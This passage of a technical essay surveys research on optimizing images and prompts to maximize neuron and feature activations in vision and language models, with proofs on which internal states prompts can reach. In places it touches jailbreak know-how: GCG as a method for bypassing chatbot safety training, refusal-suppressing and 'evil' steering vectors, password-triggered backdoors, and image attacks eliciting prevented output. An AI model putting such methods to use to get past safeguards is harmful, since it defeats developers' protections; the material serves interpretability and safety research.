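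A search counted as failed if it found no image predicted to raise the target site above its response to noise. Even by this lenient standard, a third of the searches for a one-hot state failed, compared with about 5 percent of the searches for a single site. When a search succeeded, the images generally lowered the recorded activity of the other sites while the target site stayed high, although they didn't hold every neighbor at its baseline. In their later paper, Bashivan and colleagues describe the independent control of whole populations as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

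The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much harder the extra constraints make the search. They made five images per site when they only wanted a high response, but ran the search once per site for the one-hot state. The target also didn't need to exceed its natural maximum in a one-hot state, only to be highly active.

Still, some one-hot states may be impossible to reach, however long the search runs. The model predicts each site from the same set of AlexNet activations. Suppose one site responds with strength u and its neighbor with u + v, where u and v are two features of the image that can't be negative. An image with a high u would drive the first site far above its natural maximum, and an image with a high v and zero u would do the same for the neighbor alone. But no image can activate the first site alone, because the neighbor always responds at least as strongly. More attempts might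 produce one-hot states for many of the 21 sites where the search failed, but not for a site like the first one here.

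## Optimized prompts and the neurons of language models

The evidence so far comes mostly from images, and the fourth premise assumes that it carries over to text. The most direct check is to run activation maximization on the neurons of a language model. The method worked for images in 2009, but text took much longer. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes its algorithm as the first to succeed with fluent prompts.

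### Why text resists gradient ascent

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can change from green to red in many small steps, but there is no such path from the word "green" to the word "red".

A language model first replaces each token (a word or word fragment) with an *embedding*, a fixed list of numbers. These numbers can be varied continuously, so a search can run gradient ascent on them as if they were pixels, but the result is hard to turn back into text. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the vocabulary has tokens at 0, 1 and 4, and a neuron's activation is max(0, 10 − 40·|e − 0.5|). Gradient ascent can find e = 0.5, where the activation is 10. All three tokens give an activation of 0, so only someone who can edit embeddings could produce the activation of 10.

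Bäuerle and Wexler tried to close this gap in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fed it a weighted mixture of token embeddings at each position and slowly lowered the temperature, which pushed the mixture toward one token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token almost all the weight.

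Each search began from one of the ten sentences that activated the neuron most in a large corpus. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but others never regained their starting activation. In one case, the best word for the position was "hands", but the search had reduced its weight to almost nothing by the time the temperature forced a choice. The remaining candidates were word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, and a gradient is of little use for finding such a narrow peak.

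### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues work with real tokens throughout. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that bypass chatbots' safety training. Both methods use gradients only to suggest changes, then test them by running the model.

To get a gradient for a token, EPO represents the token at each position as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the chosen token's embedding. Backpropagating through that multiplication estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the objective would change if that token took the position.

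These estimates can be badly wrong, because they assume that the slope at the current token continues to the new one. Suppose tokens have embeddings 1, 2 and 6, and a token with embedding e gives an activation of e(5 − e). At e = 1 the activation is 4 and the slope is 3. The estimated gain from moving to 2 is 3, and the true gain is 2. The estimated gain from moving to 6 is 15, but the activation actually falls by 10.

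The objective also rewards fluency:

L(t) = f(t) − λ·H(t)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation on prompt t, and H(t) is the prompt's *cross-entropy*. This is the average of −ln p over the prompt's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. More fluent text has lower cross-entropy. Twelve-token pieces of the Pile, a large public text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 40 per token. The standard deviation is 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as within the normal range.

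Nobody knows in advance which penalty weight λ will give a useful result, so EPO uses eight at once, from 0.1 to 10. One run goes as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Compute the gradients for each prompt and keep the 512 most promising tokens at every position. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with one of these.
3. Run the model on all 256 variants. For each of the eight penalty weights, keep the variant with the highest L.
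4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one of the prompts, to help the search escape from dead ends.

Two prompts from the experiments show why several penalty weights are useful. One ends in "so for example" and reads like ordinary English, with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The other is mostly gibberish, with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The gibberish prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 against 6.99), but the readable one scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 against 2.00). EPO keeps both, and the user can choose between them afterwards.

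### Neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. In one run on a neuron in layer 2, the kept prompts included these:

| Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|
| 3.7 | −0.05 |
| 4.4 | 2.54 |
| 5.6 | 3.93 |
| 7.6 | 5.89 |
| 12.0 | 6.71 |

The model assigns the tokens of the last prompt an average probability of about 1 in 160,000, which is lower than the roughly 1 in 50,000 they would get from a random pick from the vocabulary. Prompts with much lower cross-entropy already produced most of the activation, but prompts with the cross-entropy of typical text produced hardly any.

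They studied L10.N5, neuron 5 in layer 10, in more detail. It responds to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if". They ran EPO 60 times from different random prompts and compared the results with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the dataset examples. Readable prompts reached activations of about 7 or 8, so the excess is very roughly a fifth. Less fluent prompts reached up to 10.2. Optimized prompts also activated a second neuron, in layer 3, more strongly than the strongest dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6.

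The first two premises hold for at least some neurons in a language model, since prompts can activate them more strongly than even half a billion tokens of ordinary text did.

Some of the strongest prompts for L10.N5 combine phrases that people normally use one at a time, as in "ie for example" or "for EX'd example". Others contain misspellings such as "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and that its activation sums their contributions, which would explain why combining them activates it so strongly. An optimized image exploits a network in a similar way when it repeats a channel's preferred pattern across the picture.

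The search was also unreliable across the 60 runs. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. By contrast, when Xiao and Kreiman restarted their image search, the final activations varied by less than 10 percent.

One run of EPO tests about 77,000 prompts. A 12-token prompt has about 600,000 single-token variations, and there are on the order of 10⁵⁶ possible prompts of that length. Replacing tokens one at a time can also block the search. If a useful word consists of two tokens, inserting only one of them makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation.

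### Random directions in the residual stream

A neuron may be easy to activate because training gave it something to respond to, so Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that align the residual stream with random directions. The *residual stream* is the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In Pythia-12B it has 5,120 entries. The researchers drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers and measured how strongly the normalized residual stream pointed along each one.

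They compared EPO with the best of 1,024 random prompts and the best of 100 million tokens from the Pile. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO achieved the strongest alignment. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset examples were slightly better on the whole.

The result for fluent prompts may understate what such prompts can reach, since the 60 runs on L10.N5 showed how much a single run can miss. But the difference between this result and the one for that neuron could also be real. People often write phrases that introduce examples, so a fluent prompt can easily contain two of them. A random direction may not correspond to anything people write about, so the prompts that align with it best may have to be odd.

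A chatbot user can usually paste in gibberish, so an unreadable prompt proves that a state is reachable just as well as a readable one does. If a service rejects improbable text, the reachable set is smaller, and the comparison below 6 is closer to the relevant one. The token sequence also has to be converted to text and tokenized again, a check similar to saving an optimized image to a file, because the tokenizer may split the same characters differently and so change the activation.

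### Newer searches and sparse autoencoder features

Since 2024, most of this research has moved from neurons to features found by *sparse autoencoders*. These are small networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally responds to one concept. A feature, like a neuron, has one value at each token, so the same searches apply.

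Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, ran EPO on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They arbitrarily picked a GPT-2 feature that responds to text about legalization, and their first attempt found a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than anything in a sample of 3 million tokens. Because this sample was much smaller than the 500 million tokens used for L10.N5, its maximum was easier to exceed.

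*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such searches and two improvements to EPO. In the first, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the current prompts. In the second, a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text keeps the most activating tokens and replaces many of the others. Both let the search change several tokens at once. The table gives results for about a hundred features of Gemma 2 2B, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Each activation is divided by the feature's recorded maximum for a training corpus.

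| Source of the text | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 27.3 |
| EPO with GPT-4o rewriting | 3.56 | 23.1 |
| EPO with gap filling | 3.79 | 27.5 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Strongest dataset examples | 0.85 | 35.4 |

The last row casts doubt on the averages, which suggest that optimized prompts exceed the natural maximum three- or fourfold. It includes a dataset example at 35 times the dataset's maximum, which should be impossible. For some features, then, the recorded maximum must be much too low or was measured differently, and either problem would inflate the ratios for the optimized prompts too. How often one method beats another is better evidence, because dividing both activations by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. Plain EPO beat the strongest dataset example for about 95 percent of features.

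The permitted range of cross-entropies is also wide. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token, far outside what Thompson and colleagues consider normal for 12 tokens of text.

In *ADAPT*, the newest comparison, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested four methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their own method builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them, partly with gradient-guided changes and partly with more high-probability tokens. It keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. It reached a higher activation than EPO for 79 percent of features and than GCG for 70 percent. All the runs were short; EPO, for example, had 50 rounds, whereas Thompson and colleagues gave it 300.

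In this comparison, GCG beat EPO for 63 percent of features, while in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG for 92 percent. The difference probably comes mostly from scoring. Cardoso and colleagues scored prompts by raw activation, and much of EPO's optimization goes toward fluency. Graham and colleagues counted only texts within their cross-entropy range, and most of GCG's prompts fell outside it. Raw activation is the better score for finding out which states inputs can reach.

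Cardoso and colleagues also measured how much the gradient helps. They tried new token substitutions in prompts from GCG runs and checked where the successful ones fell among the gradient-ranked candidates. Candidates near the top of the list were hardly more likely to help than those further down, but the highest-ranked ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the large gains. Runs from the same starting prompt also ended at different activations, with a median spread of 20 percent of the dataset maximum.

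A fluency penalty did not stabilize the search. Cardoso and colleagues added penalties of four strengths to GCG on 50 features, chosen so that most were difficult, and stronger penalties lowered the activations across the whole set. They tested one penalty with human raters, and it did not make the prompts noticeably easier to interpret. GCG's prompts tended to be easier to interpret when their activations were higher (a correlation of 0.645), although Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found no such relationship for images.

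EPO is therefore no longer the best search for raw activation. Its results for Pythia-12B still hold as lower bounds.

A separate experiment suggests that optimized prompts, like optimized images, produce distinctive activations in the rest of the network. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) trained classifiers at each layer to distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones by their activations at the last token. The classifiers did this easily, even though the two kinds of prompts led to functionally similar outputs.

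### A ceiling from layer normalization

In an image network, a first-layer unit's weighted sum grows with the pixel values. Most language models prevent this kind of growth with *layer normalization*. Before the residual stream vector reaches a layer's neurons, this step subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. For example, the vector (3, 1, 1, −5) has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so it becomes (1, 1/3, 1/3, −5/3). The vector (30, 10, 10, −50) gives the same result.

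The normalized vector always has the same length. Let x be a residual stream vector with d entries, average μ and standard deviation σ, and let n be its normalized version, with entries nᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ. Then

‖n‖² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)²/σ² = dσ²/σ² = d,

so ‖n‖ = √d. In the example, the squares of the four entries add up to 4. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which can only make the vector slightly shorter.)

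The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, and the neuron takes a weighted sum and adds a constant of its own. Let w′ be the neuron's weights multiplied by the learned scales, and let c collect everything that does not depend on the prompt. The neuron's input is

z = w′ · n + c = √d · ‖w′‖ · cos θ + c,

where θ is the angle between w′ and n. Since a cosine is at most 1,

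z ≤ √d · ‖w′‖ + c.

For Pythia-12B, d is 5,120, so the neuron's input can be at most about 72 times the length of the scaled weight vector, plus a constant. The nonlinearity never turns a positive input into a larger output, so if this limit is positive, it also applies to the activation.

This bound covers prompts of every length. It also covers edits to the residual stream before the normalization, because adding a steering vector there, however large, changes the direction of n but cannot make it longer. Exceeding the bound requires editing the normalized vector or the neuron itself. Unlike the interval bounds for image networks, this bound doesn't loosen with depth.

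This ceiling may still be far above what prompts can achieve, because reaching it would require a prompt that points the residual stream exactly along w′. When Thompson and colleagues discuss how far EPO gets in the experiment with random directions, they mention an alignment 7.5 standard deviations above the average for random prompts. The normalized vector has length √d, so for a typical random direction v, one such standard deviation is at most about ‖v‖. The searches therefore reached roughly a tenth of the ceiling of 72‖v‖. A better search might find much stronger prompts, or there may be none to find.

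The ceiling also limits how much more strongly an optimized prompt can drive a neuron than natural text does. Leaving the constant aside, a neuron's input depends only on cos θ. If the best natural text reaches a cosine of 0.2, no prompt can produce more than five times that input, and a tenfold increase is possible only if natural text never gets above 0.1. A large negative constant weakens this limit, because natural activations may then be barely above zero, and even a moderate increase gives a high ratio.

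Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, use EPO to find prompts that move a model away from a persona such as sycophancy. They score prompts by how far the residual stream points away from the persona vector, divided by the residual stream's length. This score has a similar ceiling, the length of the persona vector. Their most effective prompts were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent.

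Sparse autoencoders usually take the residual stream before normalization as input, so the ceiling does not apply directly to their features. The residual stream's length is also limited, because the stream is a sum of outputs from layers that take normalized vectors as input, but this limit is much looser.

The ceiling comes from the architecture, not from text as such. Vision transformers also use layer normalization, and for ViT-B/16, with d = 768, the factor is about 28. Many convolutional image networks instead use *batch normalization*, which at inference subtracts a fixed average and divides by a fixed standard deviation, both estimated from training data. If a unit's input gets ten times larger relative to that average, the output does too, so batch normalization sets no ceiling. Activations in these networks are bounded only because pixel values are bounded.

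### How the excess compares with images

The best-documented fluent prompts produce activations about a fifth higher than dataset text does, whereas optimized images raised the activations of InceptionV1's channels about tenfold. Prompts therefore appear to exceed the natural range by much less than images do, but the experiments differ in several ways that make this a poor comparison.

The tenfold figure is for averages over a grid. A language model's neuron has one value at each token, so CaffeNet's goldfish unit, with its ratio of 1.8, is a closer match. The baseline for L10.N5 was also harder to beat, because it came from 500 million tokens, while the InceptionV1 baseline came from 50,000 photographs. The figure of a fifth applies only to fluent prompts. The image searches did not have to produce natural-looking pictures, and when prompts did not have to be fluent, L10.N5 reached activations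 above 10.

The search for text is also much weaker. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer incorrectly whenever a secret password appeared, then used EPO to look for the password. EPO found one-token passwords in 5 percent of attempts and never found passwords of two or three tokens. The search maximized the output scores of the wrong answers rather than a neuron's activation, but it shows that the method can easily miss an input known to exist.

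Prompt length matters too. Twelve tokens may be enough to activate a feature that responds to the phrase "for example", but a feature that responds to a whole paragraph in French may need more text than the search allows. A dataset example can then activate the feature more strongly because it is longer. All of this suggests that the true excess for language models is larger than the measured one, though nobody has shown that it is close to tenfold.

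### Two features at once

Some searches have tried to activate two features on the same token, which begins to test the third premise for text. Since a high sum can come from one feature alone, Shabalin and colleagues maximized, apart from a small offset,

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

This gives 10 for activations of 10 and 0, and 5,120 for 5 and 5, so the search strongly prefers prompts that activate both.

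They tried to combine the GPT-2 feature for legalization with one for Wonder Woman. The search failed with a reasonable fluency penalty. With a very low penalty, it found a prompt that strongly activated both features on the same token, though neither reached its maximum. Trying by hand for a few minutes produced only prompts that activated the two features on neighboring tokens.

Cardoso and colleagues used the same kind of objective on Gemma 2 2B and failed to activate some pairs of features together. If each of two features responds only to its own word, a single token may be unable to activate both. Combining a feature for a word with one for a broad topic was easier. One search also combined two topics, finding a prompt containing "Stark magnet" that activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets. A better search might also activate the pairs that failed.

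Layer normalization limits the inputs that neurons can receive, whatever search method is used. If the scaled weight vectors of several neurons are perpendicular, we can divide each neuron's input, excluding its constant, by the length of its scaled weight vector. The squares of the resulting numbers add up to at most d, because they are squared components of the same vector n. One neuron in Pythia-12B could in principle reach 72, but two could not both exceed 51. A hundred could not all exceed 7.2, which is about as high as EPO got with a single random direction.

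## Which internal states a prompt can reproduce

When a search fails to activate two features together, a better search might still succeed. Settling which states prompts can produce therefore requires an argument that covers every input. Two recent papers provide such arguments, and although their conclusions seem to conflict, they can both be right because the proofs allow different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers of the usual design are surjective, so every internal state has an input that produces it. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost surely puts a language model into states that no prompt produces.

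### Every state has a preimage among real vectors

In most current language models, each layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. If x is the vector that enters the layer, LN(x) its normalized version and f the layer's own computation, the vector that leaves is

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Engineers call this arrangement *pre-layer normalization*. Because LN(x) has a limited length, f(LN(x)) does too. The layer can therefore change x only by a limited amount, however large x is.

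Suppose the state is a single number. The normalization turns x into x/√(1 + x²), which lies between −1 and 1, and f multiplies the result by −3, so the layer changes its input by at most 3. The layer can output 5, because an input of 2 gives at most 5, an input of 8 gives at least 5, and the output changes continuously between them. The input that gives 5 is about 7.98. The same argument works for any other target.

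For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Let M be the most that the layer can add, let y be the target, and consider the map

F(x) = y − f(LN(x)).

The output of F has norm at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps a ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. Therefore some point x* satisfies x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Rearranging gives x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, so the input x* produces the target.

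The proof requires only that f be continuous, so it holds however the model is trained. The small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero keeps the normalization continuous. The proof also covers a whole sequence of vectors at once. A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a small feed-forward network, each in this arrangement. A chain of surjective maps is surjective, so the result extends to any number of stacked blocks.

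Without the normalization and the added copy of x, the same components can fail to be surjective:

- A two-layer feed-forward network with ReLUs fails if all the weights leading to one of its outputs are positive, because that output can't fall below its constant. The same happens with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.
- Standard attention outputs a weighted average of transformed vectors from the sequence. For some parameter settings, a vector's weight in its own average shrinks exponentially as the vector grows. The second output then stays bounded whenever the first one does.
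- If the normalization comes after the addition, every output has the form of a normalized vector, so the outputs can't fill the space.

Attention and feed-forward networks can fail to be surjective across a whole region of parameter values, not just at isolated points. Linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, is almost always surjective without normalization.

Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for preimages in GPT-2. Their targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. They adjusted one input vector at a time, using 200 steps of gradient descent for each, and found vectors that made the model produce every target. The search took about ten seconds per token.

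A chatbot user can't supply these vectors, because every token has a fixed embedding. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their results assume direct control over the embeddings and don't apply directly to prompts. The theorem is a much better fit for image generators that start from random noise, because the noise is a vector of real numbers. If the generator uses no further randomness, then for any given picture there is some starting noise that produces it, although an ordinary user doesn't choose the noise either.

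### Every prompt has its own state

Mishra and colleagues build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a transformer language model almost surely gives each prompt a different state at its last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random parameter values with which training begins.

For two given prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their states when the model has parameters θ. Near every point, a power series reproduces the model's operations exactly, so h is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one parameter setting in which the two states differ, so h can't be zero everywhere. Random initial parameters therefore have probability zero of making the states coincide. They also prove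 that gradient descent cannot map a region of parameter settings with positive volume into a set with no volume, so this probability is still zero after training.

The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the proof's conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two identical.

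Different prompts produce different states, so the states identify the prompt. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. One can therefore try every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keep the one whose state matches, and continue with the second. For 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 600,000 trials, although there are about 10⁵⁶ possible prompts. The procedure requires the state at every position. SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' version of this procedure, uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average.

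The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. A vector of 5,120 entries, each stored in 16 bits, can take at most 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ values, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶⁰. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once they can be about 5,250 tokens long, so some prompts must share exactly the same state, but finding such a pair by chance is unlikely.

### Steered states have no exact preimage among prompts

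Steering shifts the residual stream by the same vector at every token position. The states that prompts produce are separate points, and a random shift has probability zero of moving one of them exactly onto another.

Researchers usually make a steering vector by averaging the activations over prompts that show some behavior and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering with such a vector, as with a random one, almost surely produces a state that no prompt can reproduce, provided that each group contains at least two prompts and that the prompts vary in length and wording.

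A small example shows why one prompt per group isn't enough. Suppose the prompt that shows the behavior has state 4 and the prompt that doesn't has state 1. The steering vector is then 3, and adding it to 1 gives 4, which is the state of the prompt that shows the behavior. If we add a prompt with state 7 to the first group and one with state 2 to the second, the averages are 5.5 and 1.5 and the steering vector is 4. Steering now moves 1 to 5 and 2 to 6, and none of the four prompts produces either state.

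Someone could still design a vector that makes the state at one token match the state another prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two sequences of states would almost surely differ at the next token.

The one-number layer from the surjectivity proof shows how this fits with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings 0, 1 and 4.

| Input | Output | Is the input a token? |
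|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | −1.12 | yes |
| 4 | 1.09 | yes |
| 2.83 | 0 | no |
| 7.98 | 5 | no |

The layer is surjective if any number can be an input, but it isn't injective, because 0 and 2.83 give the same output. Restricting the inputs to tokens makes it injective, but then it can produce almost none of the outputs. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) calls the unrestricted inputs soft prompts and the token inputs hard prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes arbitrary inputs, on which transformers aren't invertible, from suitably restricted inputs, on which they are.

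### Exact and approximate matches

An exact match is a strict standard. A random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of having only three decimals, yet some three-decimal number always lies within 0.0005 of it. The theorem about random vectors also applies to a vector a billionth as long as the residual stream, even though adding it would make no practical difference to what the model writes.

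For a target state t, the more useful quantity is the distance to the nearest state that a prompt produces:

δ(t) = min ‖f(s) − t‖, taken over all permitted prompts s.

Mishra and colleagues' theorem implies that δ(t) is almost surely above zero for a steered state t. But the later layers compute a continuous function, so a prompt whose state is close enough to t gives nearly the same next-token probabilities. How close it must be depends on the model, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

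The same argument applies to images. There are only finitely many 8-bit images, about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ at 224 × 224 pixels, so almost no point in activation space can be reached exactly by one of them. Yet Sabour and colleagues brought thousands of activations close to chosen values with small changes to a photograph. Pixels cover the space of inputs more finely than tokens do. Rounding an image to 8 bits barely changes it, whereas text has no such small steps.

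If an edit to a model's internal state is very strong, we can show that no prompt produces a state close to the edited one. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a stack of transformer blocks never moves a vector by more than some constant C, whatever the rest of the sequence contains. A prompt's vectors start as token embeddings plus position vectors, so if these sums have length at most E, no prompt can produce a state longer than E + C. If E + C is 100, for example, adding a steering vector of length 250 to any natural state gives a state of length at least 150, which is at least 50 away from every state a prompt can produce. The bound doesn't show whether prompts can reproduce milder edits.

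Jiang and Haghtalab use the constant C to prove that even soft prompts have limits during generation. If a model feeds its output vector back in as the next input, the following output must lie within C of that vector, so no choice of input vectors can produce two successive outputs that are farther apart.

### Counting prompts

Counting gives an idea of how close prompts can come to a typical point in activation space. Splitting the range of each of the 5,120 entries in Pythia-12B's residual stream in half divides the space into 2⁵¹²⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁴¹, cells. Even if each of the 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens landed in a different cell, they would reach only one cell in 10¹⁴⁸⁵. A prompt that landed in the same cell as the target point would still match it only coarsely, with each entry in the correct half of its range. Prompts outnumber the cells only when they are longer than roughly 330 tokens.

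An empty cell might still have an occupied neighbor, so it helps to repeat the calculation with angles. In a space with 5,120 axes, the directions within an angle θ of a given direction make up at most about (sin θ)⁵¹²⁰ of all directions. N prompts can cover at most N times that share. If we set this product to 1, we get

sin θ = N^(−1/5120).

No arrangement of N prompts can bring one of them much closer than this θ to a typical direction.

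| Prompt length in tokens | Smallest angle to a typical direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 77° | 0.22 |
| 100 | 54° | 0.59 |
| 330 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 7° | 0.99 |

Unrelated directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so an angle of 77° is a poor match. This also makes the results of the searches for optimized prompts look better. With 12 tokens, EPO reached about a tenth of the maximum that layer normalization allows for a random direction, or a cosine of about 0.1. A perfect search could have done only about twice as well for most such directions.

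For long prompts, the number of possible prompts no longer rules anything out, but the states they produce could still all lie in a small part of the space. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the distances between last-token states grew with prompt length at first and then leveled off. Longer prompts therefore don't keep reaching new regions, though they might fill the same region more densely.

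Steered states are also not typical points. They start from a natural state, and the usual steering vector is a difference between averages of natural states, so the states that prompts produce must vary to some extent along its direction. We therefore can't use the counting argument to determine how close prompts come to steered states.

### Inverting steered states in small models

Mishra and colleagues measured some of these distances in three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with 10 prompts for each.

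The first method, SipIt, recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. It failed on steered activations at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token produced a state anywhere near the target. Choosing the nearest token at each position anyway usually produced the original prompt or something very close to it, even with stronger steering. The model responded to these reconstructed prompts as it normally would without steering.

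This is good evidence that no prompt of the same length reproduces the whole sequence of steered states, even approximately, but weaker evidence about longer prompts. At the first position the model has processed one token, so there are only as many natural states as tokens in the vocabulary, a few hundred thousand at most. A longer prompt could produce a closer state at a later position, and SipIt doesn't search for one.

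Mishra and colleagues therefore also tried longer prompts, using the vector that suppresses refusals. They placed up to 64 examples of other questions with steered answers before the test question. They compared the activations at the question and answer with those that steering had produced without any examples. In the Llama model, the distance between the two was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples made the model refuse less often. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

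The total distance can be misleading here. Suppose steering moves the state by 10 in some direction, and a set of examples moves it by 8 in the same direction and by 12 at right angles to it. The remaining distance is

√((10 − 8)² + 12²) ≈ 12.2,

which is more than the 10 that separated the states without any examples. Yet the examples have produced 80 percent of the intended change. If the behavior depends mainly on that one direction, such a prompt could have much the same effect as steering while its overall state moves farther away. Measuring the two parts separately would show whether this happened in the Llama model.

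The examples were also not the product of a search for matching activations. Running a method such as EPO with the distance to the steered state as its objective would be a harder test. Mishra and colleagues did try a few other approaches:

- An automatic prompt optimizer, which they set to reproduce the steered text, mostly wrote prompts that quoted part of the steered answer and asked for more. Neither the text nor the activations matched.
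- When they showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text, it did so word for word, but its activations at those tokens still differed from the steered ones.
- They placed between 1 and 15 freely chosen vectors before a prompt and optimized them, but even these did not reproduce the steered text. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem doesn't apply in this case, because it requires every input vector to be free, and the tokens of the question stayed fixed.

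The copying experiment shows that a model can write the same text from quite different internal states. Users may therefore be able to elicit a behavior even when no prompt reproduces the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt may get around a model's safeguards without producing anything like those activations. They warn against inferring from a successful edit that some prompt does the same thing internally.

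Some steered states are closer to the states that prompts produce because researchers design them that way. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) develops steering methods that imitate a prompt's effect and measures how far their activations are from the prompt's. In some layers, several methods produced activations close to the prompt's, although their steering vectors had little in common. How far a steered state is from the states prompts can reach therefore depends on how the edit is constructed, and Mishra and colleagues tested only two kinds of vector.

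### Images as inputs to language models

Many language models now accept images as well as text. Typically, an image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any token's embedding. A slight change to a pixel changes them slightly, so a search can follow gradients from the language model's activations back to the pixels. Images are the language model inputs most similar to those in the vision experiments.

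Image inputs also avoid the limit set by the number of possible short prompts. If each axis of Pythia-12B's residual stream were divided into a million intervals, there would still be far more 8-bit images than cells.

An image can't set the encoder's output to arbitrary values. Suppose the encoder passes on 256 vectors with 4,096 entries each. Those roughly one million numbers are all computed from 150,528 pixel values, so nearly all combinations are out of reach, as in the wide first layer of InceptionV1. The state at a single token position has only a few thousand entries, so counting dimensions doesn't rule out an image that brings it close to a chosen value, although the limits on pixel values or the encoder's own constraints might.

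Jiang and Haghtalab cite several studies in which researchers optimized images until a model that reads pictures and text produced output its developers had tried to prevent. These attacks control what the model writes, which is much less demanding than controlling its full internal state. The copying experiment showed that the same text can come from very different activations.

The theorems about prompts don't settle whether an image can reproduce a steered state. Nikolaou and colleagues describe extending their result to multimodal models as an open problem, and Mishra and colleagues' proof covers only token sequences. If we treat pixel values as continuous, the states that images produce at one position could fill a solid region, and a steered state could then land inside it with nonzero probability.

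One could test this by choosing a steered state as the target, keeping the text fixed, and using gradient descent to find the image that produces the closest state. For comparison, one would run the same search on states produced by real photographs, as with invented targets in vision networks. If the search got roughly as close to the steered states as to the photograph states, images could reproduce edits that token prompts apparently cannot.
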